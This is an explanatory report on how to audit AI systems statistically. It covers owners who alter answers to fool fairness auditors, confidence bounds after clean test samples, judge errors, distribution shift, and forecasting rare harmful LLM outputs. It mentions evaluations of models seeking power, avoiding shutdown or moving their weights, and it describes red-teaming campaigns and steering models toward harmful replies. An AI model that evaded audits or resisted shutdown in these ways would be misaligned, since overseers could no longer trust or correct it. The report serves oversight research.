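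Owners have much less freedom when their choice of model is restricted. Verma and colleagues tested this on three data sets, limiting the owner to either logistic regression (a simple linear method) or a small neural network. The changes were consistently smaller than the theoretical bounds. For logistic regression on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, very little change was possible once the auditor had used more than about 50 queries.

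The two results are consistent if the limits on the owner are real. But Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out that an owner can change a model's decisions without retraining it, by overriding the output for individual inputs. A lender that declares a logistic regression may therefore be able to produce decisions that no logistic regression would. To rely on the declared model family, an auditor has to confirm that the lender uses nothing else, which she can't do with a limited number of queries. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

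### Checking answers against prior knowledge

An auditor who already knows some of the correct answers can use them to detect tampering. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues report that this works if the system's owner doesn't know exactly which answers the auditor has. Verma and colleagues note that the audit remains vulnerable if those answers are public. A regulator that checks a lender against a published data set therefore has weaker protection than one that uses private records.

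The auditor could also include check queries, for which she already knows what the system should reply, perhaps because she asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the system gives a different reply during the audit, she has evidence that the owner treats auditors differently.

The auditor needs many such checks because a few altered answers can change the result of a fairness audit. With 200 people from each of two groups, each answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two altered answers can hide a one-point gap. If 50 of the 400 queries are checks and the owner can't identify them, there is only about a 23% chance that at least one altered answer is a check. Altering an answer helps the owner more if one group is small, because each answer then moves that group's rate further.

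### Hiding which queries count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose an audit in which the owner can't tell which answers the auditor will use. The owner and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The owner runs its system on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone look up entries in a database without revealing which ones.

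The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, so the owner's trade secrets are no more exposed. The technique is also fast. In tests reported by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, a retrieval took about one millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

An owner who wants to hide unfairness now has to alter answers throughout the candidate set, and so is more likely to alter the answer to a check query. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting owners who try to hide half the gap between groups in their models' decisions, assuming 50 check queries that each have an 80% chance of going unrecognised. In a COMPAS audit of racial differences, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. In an audit of a hate-speech classifier for differences between languages, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The classifier's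 gap was less than one percentage point and the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidate set, so the owner had few answers to alter.

These percentages come from a formula, and the experiments didn't include an owner who was trying to avoid detection. For the hidden audits, the formula also assumes that the owner removes the entire gap from the candidate set, to allow for an unlucky draw. An owner willing to accept roughly even odds of passing would only have to reduce the gap to the permitted level. In the COMPAS example, that owner would alter 78 answers instead of 156, and the chance of detection would fall to about 68%, the same as in the ordinary audit.

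Even when the sample is hidden, the owner can still treat inputs outside the candidate set differently, because both sides know what the set contains. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest that an owner could process encrypted queries without seeing their contents, which would let the auditor send any input. However, running a model on encrypted inputs takes far more computing power and often requires the owner to modify the model.

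## What a clean sample permits an auditor to claim

An auditor who draws 10,000 inputs at random and finds no violation might report with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.03%. This rate is an average over the test distribution, so it can be much higher for some users than for others. The 0.03% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and a system with a rate of 0.02% and one with no violations could both produce the same report. The claim assumes that the auditor drew the inputs independently, recognised every violation and received the same replies that customers get.

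### What the 95% refers to

The 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct ceiling, not to the probability that this particular system is below the ceiling. Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 lenders whose systems all have a violation rate of 0.04%. About 18 of the audits will come out clean, and in those the auditor will report a ceiling of 0.03%, which is too low. In the other 982, she will see at least one violation and report a ceiling of 0.047% or more, which is correct. The method fails in only 1.8% of audits, within the 5% allowed, but those failures include every clean audit.

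To get a probability for one system, the auditor has to add a prior, which states how likely she considered each violation rate before the audit. Suppose she considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. A clean sample of n draws has probability (1 − p)^n, so she now weights each rate p by that amount. The share of the total weight above some rate b works out as

(1 − b)^(n+1).

With n = 10,000 and b = 0.03%, this is about 5%, so she can say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%. The same prior gives an expected violation rate of 1/(n + 2). *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses this formula for failure rates after clean tests.

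This prior happens to give the same figure as the confidence bound, but few people would hold it, because it implies a 99% chance, before any testing, that the system breaks the rule on more than 1% of inputs. A regulator who knew that every lender's violation rate was 0.04% would put the probability of a rate below 0.03% at zero, however many clean replies the auditor collected.

An auditor may not be able to state a full prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a method that requires only her confidence that the rate meets some engineering goal, then assumes the most pessimistic prior that fits. Suppose she is 50% confident that the rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to claim that it is no higher than 0.03%. The most pessimistic prior for that claim gives equal probability to a rate of exactly 0.01% and a rate just above 0.03%. A clean sample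 of 10,000 has a 36.8% chance at the first rate and a 5.0% chance at the second, so she can be 88% sure that the claim is true.

### A low rate at a large scale

At a billion requests a day, a violation rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 violations daily. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same rate would mean 750,000 violations a day. The audit can't rule out violations on this scale, though it doesn't show that they occur. To lower the upper bound to an average of one violation a day at a billion requests, the auditor would need about three billion clean queries, or three days of the system's entire traffic.

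### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur, of the security firm APIsec's research group, measures the strength of a clean result by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at one violation rate divided by the chance at another. Her preprint compares each rate with half that rate, as a developer might after claiming to have halved the number of harmful replies.

A clean sample of 10,000 is 149 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. But it is only 1.65 times as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely before seeing the sample would give the lower one a probability of 62% afterward.

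Kaur calculates how many clean, independent prompts an auditor needs for claims of different strength:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift twofold towards half this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold towards half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
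| The odds shift a hundredfold towards half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The auditor can also state an upper bound at any sample size, though a small sample gives a loose one. The shift in odds she needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, needs a hundredfold shift.

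Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result can't shift the odds even twofold if the higher of the two rates is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other evidence. Ten times as many prompts would lower this threshold tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm falls below it, because nobody has good figures for how often models give dangerous help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons.

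The preprint also shows that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single failure. On a benchmark of 520 prompts with candidate failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, a clean result is 1.68 times as likely at the lower rate, while exactly one failure is only 1.19 times as likely at the higher rate. One failure is weak evidence here because it is unsurprising at either rate. If the lower rate is still half the higher one, a single failure becomes the stronger evidence when the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

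Kaur's main illustration of this result uses a failure rate of 1%. A clean result then carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. This comparison is easy to misread because both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. A system with a 1% rate would fail on about five of the 520 prompts, so seeing just one failure lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of nearly seven. That failure still proves that the system can fail, whatever it implies about the rate.

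An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, a shift that would otherwise take about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure shifts the odds only 1.5-fold. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the campaign works on models already known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones. She must also count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker sent a hundred prompts, because each prompt depended on the earlier replies.

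### Eight test suites compared

Kaur applied these calculations to eight test suites for language models. The only thing the calculations take from each suite is its number of prompts. The harm rates are assumptions, the same for every suite, so the comparison can't show which suite has the best prompts. For the five suites that Kaur names in the text, the formulas give:

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% |
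|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% |

On each of the eight suites except XSTest, a system with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Comparing two models with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 3,700 prompts per model, more than any of the suites has. The chance is 59% with the largest suite and 23% with AdvBench.

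The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would not put an upper bound on how often a chatbot writes something harmful.

### Prompts that repeat each other

The clean-sample formula assumes independent draws, but developers often build test prompts from templates. Suppose an auditor writes 400 templates and fills in each one 25 times to get 10,000 prompts. If the system handles one prompt from a template well, it will probably handle the others well too, so they add less information than prompts from new templates would.

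Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With m = 25 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 10,000 prompts are worth about 2,941 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. If every prompt in a template always gets the same result, r is 1, and the auditor has only 400 independent draws and a bound of 0.75%.

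Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the clean-sample formula gives only an approximation. One alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own violation rate. With m = 25 and r = 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.06%. With either method, the auditor can't estimate r from a clean sample, because it has no violations whose clustering she could measure. She has to use a figure from tests of similar systems or assume the worst case.

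Measured correlations can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for clusters can triple the standard error of a benchmark score, equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample. The usual corrections are too small when there are few clusters, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that sets of questions for language models often come from only two to ten sources.

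### Prompts and responses

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 prompts, collects five replies to each and finds all 10,000 clean. She has only 2,000 independent draws, so she can claim with 95% confidence that a random prompt has at most a 0.15% chance of producing at least one violation in five replies. A single reply can't be more likely to contain a violation than a set of five, so the same bound holds per reply. She can't claim 0.03%, the bound for 10,000 independent draws, unless she knows that replies to the same prompt are independent.

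Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. Users receive individual replies, so the share of replies that are harmful matters more to them, but the card doesn't give it. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful replies, the observed rate per reply was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

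Sending each prompt only once can miss intermittent failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent prompts about safety and security to a small open model 100 times each. About 5.5% of replies failed at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 7.6% failed at temperature 1. Another version of the study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counts gibberish as a failure, so not every failure was harmful.

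Repeated replies to a single prompt can also support a bound for that prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. With 299 clean, independent replies, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1%, but the bound would not apply to any other prompt.

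### When the judge makes mistakes

A sample can look clean because nobody noticed a violation, but some systems make violations easy to recognise. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes a test of the computer that shuts down the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Testers simulated 5,000 emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, and the correct response was always to shut down the reactor. A program can check the loan form's interest cap just as easily.

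Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is harder, and auditors often use another language model, called a judge, to do it. Suppose the judge catches half of all violations. If it flags nothing in 10,000 replies, the rate of violations it would catch is below 0.03%, so the rate of all violations is below 0.06%. In general, the auditor divides her bound by the share of violations the judge catches.

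She has to measure that share on replies that people have labelled as violations. If the audited system has produced none, the examples have to come from other systems, and judges may perform differently on those. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. One judge's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

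A judge's verdicts can also depend on how the auditor words its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 wordings, and the share of the model DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth less than two independent ones.

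False alarms cause a different problem. If the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless replies, it will flag about 30 in an audit of 10,000 even if the system is perfect. People can review every flagged reply, which removes the false alarms but doesn't recover any violations that the judge missed. The auditor can instead correct the overall rate with a formula set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

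true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the judge flags 40 of 10,000 replies, catches 80% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The corrected violation rate is about 0.13%, but it would be 0.25% if the false-alarm rate were 0.2%, and zero if it were 0.4%. The auditor needs thousands of labelled harmless replies to tell these false-alarm rates apart reliably. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calculates confidence intervals that include both the uncertainty about the judge and the uncertainty from the test sample.

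### Many categories and small groups

Safety reports often give separate results for categories such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. If an auditor calculates a 95% bound for each of 20 categories, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 64%.

She can fix this by dividing the 5% risk among the 20 bounds, as she did for the loan forms with varying quotes, so that each bound gets a risk of 0.25%. This is the Bonferroni method, which *RubricWorld* (2026) uses for a similar set of guarantees. With 500 clean draws in each category, each bound rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. As with the loan forms, she doesn't need the correction if she plans a single claim about all 20 categories and makes it only if every sample is clean.

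The violation rate in a small group can also be high even when the overall rate is below the bound. Suppose 1% of applicants fill in the loan form in a minority language and the system quotes 2% of them an illegal rate. If everyone else gets a legal quote, the overall violation rate is 0.02%, which is below the 0.03% ceiling. A random sample of 10,000 would include only about 100 of these applicants and would contain no violations 13.5% of the time. After a clean sample, the auditor can say only that the violation rate for this group is below about 3%.

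*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that most models did slightly worse on non-English safety prompts, including Qwen3-235B, whose score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures can also cluster on certain questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 clinical questions and found that high-risk answers recurred on a minority of the questions, a pattern that an average over all 200 would hide.

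### From test inputs to users' inputs

A bound on the violation rate under the test distribution does not limit the violation rate in use unless the auditor assumes something about how the test distribution relates to the distribution of inputs in use. Kaur proves this with a more extreme case of the kind Srivastava studied, in which the inputs that produce violations are almost absent from testing but make up nearly everything users send.

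An auditor can assume that no set of inputs is more than M times as likely in use as in testing. This applies to the set of inputs that produce violations, so the violation rate in use is at most M times the rate in testing. With M = 100, a bound of 0.03% on the rate in testing becomes a bound of 3% on the rate in use. In the earlier example, the eight loan forms that produce illegal quotes make up 0.14% of uniformly drawn forms but 2% of real applications, so M must be at least 14.4.

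Bishop and Povyakalo apply this rule to systems that handle several classes of input. In their example, testers ran 3,000 tests across five classes without a failure, which gives a 95% bound of 0.1% if each class is as common in use as it was in the tests. Only six tests, or 0.2%, came from the rarest class. If that class really makes up 10.2% of use, it is 51 times as common as in testing, and the bound rises to 5.1%. (An exact calculation gives 4.0%.)

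An auditor can fix this by testing rare classes more heavily. With 300 extra tests of the rarest class, the bound for the worst ten-point increase in any one class falls to about 0.23%. With 300 extra tests of every class, it returns to 0.1%. This works only if the test inputs within each class resemble the ones users send. If users send a kind of input that the tests never include, M is infinite and the rule gives no bound.

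The other assumption uses total variation, t, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The violation rate can't differ between them by more than t, so the auditor adds t to her bound. If t is one percentage point, 0.03% becomes 1.03%. In the loan example, the eight bad forms alone show that t is at least 1.86 points. To keep the final bound at 0.1%, she would need t to be at most 0.07 points, or M to be at most about 3.3 under the multiplication rule.

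Adding t allows for the worst case. A shift of a given size can raise or lower a model's error rate, depending on whether it makes the inputs the model gets wrong more or less common (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026), and the auditor usually can't know which will happen. She also needs a justified upper limit on t, which a small sample from deployment doesn't provide if the distribution could take any form (*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, 2026).

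Other measures of distance are poor substitutes when violations are rare. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that the testing and deployment distributions can be extremely close in Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance even when rare failures are far worse in deployment. A change to one input in a million barely affects these distances, but it can double a violation rate of one in a million.

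### How different benchmarks are from real use

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 among benchmark prompts, depending on the method, and 0.057 or 0.055 between benchmark prompts and queries.

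These scores don't give the auditor a value for M or t, so she can't use them to convert a bound on test inputs into a bound for users. Users also write about so many subjects that their queries may have little in common. The sample covers ordinary conversations, and Kaur cautions that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, for which there seems to be no large public collection.

Knowing how common each type of request is can at least help an auditor interpret category scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weighted benchmark results by how often users made each kind of request. Sexual content and violent extremism had similar refusal rates on the benchmark, but after weighting, users' estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times their exposure to violent extremism. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed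 five benchmark developers and found a lack of clarity about the wider problem of how to make results apply outside the test.

### Wording the claim

Published results often omit the numbers needed to calculate a bound. In a preliminary review of nine documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover how to interpret results.

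An audit statement should also identify what the auditor tested. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect scores entirely because their providers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores apply to the models with their filters, and a customer who used either model without the filters could see different results.

Suppose the auditor of the loan form draws her 10,000 inputs from real applications and finds no illegal quotes. Her audit supports the statement on the right. The lender might be tempted to publish the one on the left, which treats 95% confidence as the probability that the system is safe and a low rate of illegal quotes as zero.

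| Overstated | Supported by the audit |
|---|---|
| "Independent auditors tested our loan system 10,000 times and are 95% certain that it never quotes an illegal rate." | "We drew 10,000 applications independently and at random from those the lender received in June, and submitted each one once to version 3 of its loan system. A program compared every quote with the legal cap and found none above it. We conclude with 95% confidence that version 3 would quote an illegal rate on at most 0.03% of June's applications. Our method sets this ceiling too low in at most 5% of audits. If no set of applications becomes more than twice as common as it was in June, the ceiling for later applications is 0.06%. Illegal quotes may still occur, and they may be more frequent for some groups of applicants. We did not test other versions of the system." |

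## Whether violations rarer than the budget can reveal can still be measured

If one input in a million produces a violation, an auditor with 10,000 queries will usually see none. With the clean-sample formula, she can then claim only that the rate is below 0.03%, which is 300 times the true rate. To support a lower figure, she needs an assumption about the system or access to more than its replies. Engineers argued over the same problem in the 1990s, because aircraft and nuclear plants needed software with failure rates far too low to confirm by testing.

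### Failure rates that nobody can test

Civil aircraft flight-control software has to meet a target of about one failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this stricter target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Even for the target of one failure per billion hours, the clean-sample formula requires about three billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 342,000 years on one copy.

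The expected wait is so long partly because flight software takes in about ten new inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could try ten a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. The number of inputs limits the test, as it does for an auditor with a query budget.

Some developers hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in ten billion. Testers can measure each version's failure rate, but Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can establish independence at failure rates this low. To show directly that both versions fail on at most one input in ten billion, testers would need about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure,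 as many as they would need to show the same rate for a single program.

Others hoped to extrapolate from the debugging record. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six measurements as testers removed bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which implies that each repair cuts the failure rate about fourfold. Even if that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for the ten-hour flight, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. They might have to remove even more, because the rate fell only about 1.5-fold per bug over the last four measurements. At that pace, they would have to remove nearly 70.

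### What testing can establish

Testing can verify more modest targets. Butler and Finelli call a rate between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour "moderate reliability". For a rate of 10⁻⁴, testers need about 30,000 failure-free hours, or four months with ten copies running in parallel. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that engineers can often predict reliability accurately when the goal is modest. He also cites his 1993 work with Strigini, which found that a feasible period of failure-free testing supports only fairly modest claims.

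Littlewood says those claims require test inputs that are statistically representative of the inputs in use. He also recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the repair, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. If an auditor finds an illegal quote after 9,000 queries and the lender corrects it, the auditor's count has to start again from zero.

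Longer debugging brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood cites data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. In a command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

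### Forecasting from the prompts closest to failure

When a language model's replies to the same prompt vary, an auditor can measure each prompt's probability of producing a violation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate it for each prompt in a small evaluation set, then use the highest values to forecast the highest probability among the much larger number of prompts that users send.

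Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, so that Q(1,000) is the threshold for the top 0.1% of prompts. Extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that under fairly general conditions the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. On this assumption, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores, which gives

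−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants determined by the fit.

Suppose an auditor measures 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above one in 100,000. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 11.5, or by a sixth. If it keeps falling by a sixth with every tenfold increase in n, she gets these forecasts:

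| Number of prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.001% | measured |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.007% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 0.034% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.13% | forecast |

Small changes at the top of the evaluation set have a large effect on the forecast. If the threshold for the top 0.1% had been two in 100,000 instead of one, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.13%, almost four times as high.

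Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, using prompts that asked how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

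A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error, because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

They also forecast the chance of at least one violation among as many as 500,000 prompts. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a violation, there is a 63% chance of at least one. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

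Another set of tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and moving the model's weights or important information elsewhere. The prompts were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no evaluation prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast matters most.

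An auditor with only query access would find the method much harder to use. In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues read the probability that the model assigned to one specific harmful text, however small, instead of sampling replies. An auditor who sees only replies has to repeat each prompt and count violations. If she uses 10,000 queries to get 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, she can't reliably distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero. When Jones and colleagues tried this version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

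The forecast is an estimate without error bars, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work. It is valid only if users' prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts and the ten highest scores already follow the shape of the tail. Suppose one user prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a violation. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 evaluation prompts contains it, in which case the forecast is the same as if the phrase had no effect. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 user prompts contains it. Levy and Perl use a bell curve to extend a classifier's confidence scores, and their method has the same weakness.

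The longest of these forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but they did not have the resources to check.

### Making violations common, then correcting for it

An auditor who over-samples suspicious forms can correct for this by weighting each result. Importance sampling uses the same correction to study rare events, drawing from a distribution in which they are common.

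Suppose a chatbot opens its reply to a certain prompt with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, and 30% of those replies are harmful. If no other replies are harmful, the true rate is three in 100,000. An auditor who samples 1,000 replies has a 97% chance of seeing no violation. She could instead alter the chatbot so that it opens with "Sure" half the time and is otherwise unchanged. Each of those replies gets a weight of

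0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

In 1,000 replies from the altered chatbot, she should see about 150 harmful ones. Her estimate is then 150 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or three in 100,000, with a standard error of about 8% of that figure. To get the same precision from the original chatbot, she would need about 5.9 million replies.

Now suppose she has overlooked a second route to harm. The original chatbot opens two in 10,000 replies with "Here", and half of those are harmful, which brings the true rate of harmful replies to 13 in 100,000. The altered chatbot opens only one in 10,000 replies with "Here", because half its replies open with "Sure". In 95% of audits, her 1,000 replies will include no harmful one that opens with "Here", and she will report about three in 100,000. In nearly all the others she will see just one, which has a weight of 2 and raises her estimate to about 200 in 100,000. The average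 over many audits is correct, but nearly every audit is badly wrong, and the usual standard error does not reveal this in the 95% that miss the second route.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method on language models. They alter a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal states, which makes harmful replies more likely. They calculate the vector from the difference between the model's average internal states on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or use the altered model for only the first few tokens.

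The experiments began with 313 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get around safety training. When the model Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. Importance sampling with 1,000 replies per request generally matched the rates from 10,000 ordinary replies, and across all the experiments it needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling.

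Angell and colleagues could check these estimates only for requests that had produced at least one harmful reply in ordinary sampling, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹². An auditor would have to sample about 200 billion ordinary replies to expect a single violation at that rate.

An estimate for one prompt also reveals little about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and found that rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. For the request with the 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate, the most harmful rewording had an estimated rate of 0.15%.

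They then used 30% of these reworded requests to forecast the highest rates among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but this was an easy test. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The split was also random, so nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both groups.

This form of importance sampling requires the model's weights and produces an estimate. To make up for the queries she lacks, the auditor has to assume that the altered model produces every important kind of violation often enough for her to see it. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the model's word probabilities and the ability to write the start of its reply.

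*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, which samples whole replies from a distribution that favours those a judge scores highly. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a series of random changes and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that produces the desired distribution in the long run. The experiments measured the readability of text from a small model trained on simple stories, so they don't show how well the method would estimate the risk of harmful replies.

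### Estimating from a model's internal states

Low-probability estimation starts from a narrower problem, which Wu and Hilton set out in 2024. The task is to estimate how often a model that always picks its most likely next token will pick one particular token, on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for doing this when the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

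Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over inputs, searching for inputs that make the model pick the target token. For the rarest tokens, the search often found none and gave an estimate of zero. As an alternative, they recorded the model's internal state near its output for many inputs, split each state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and combined parts from different inputs. 10,000 recorded states give 100 million combinations to check.

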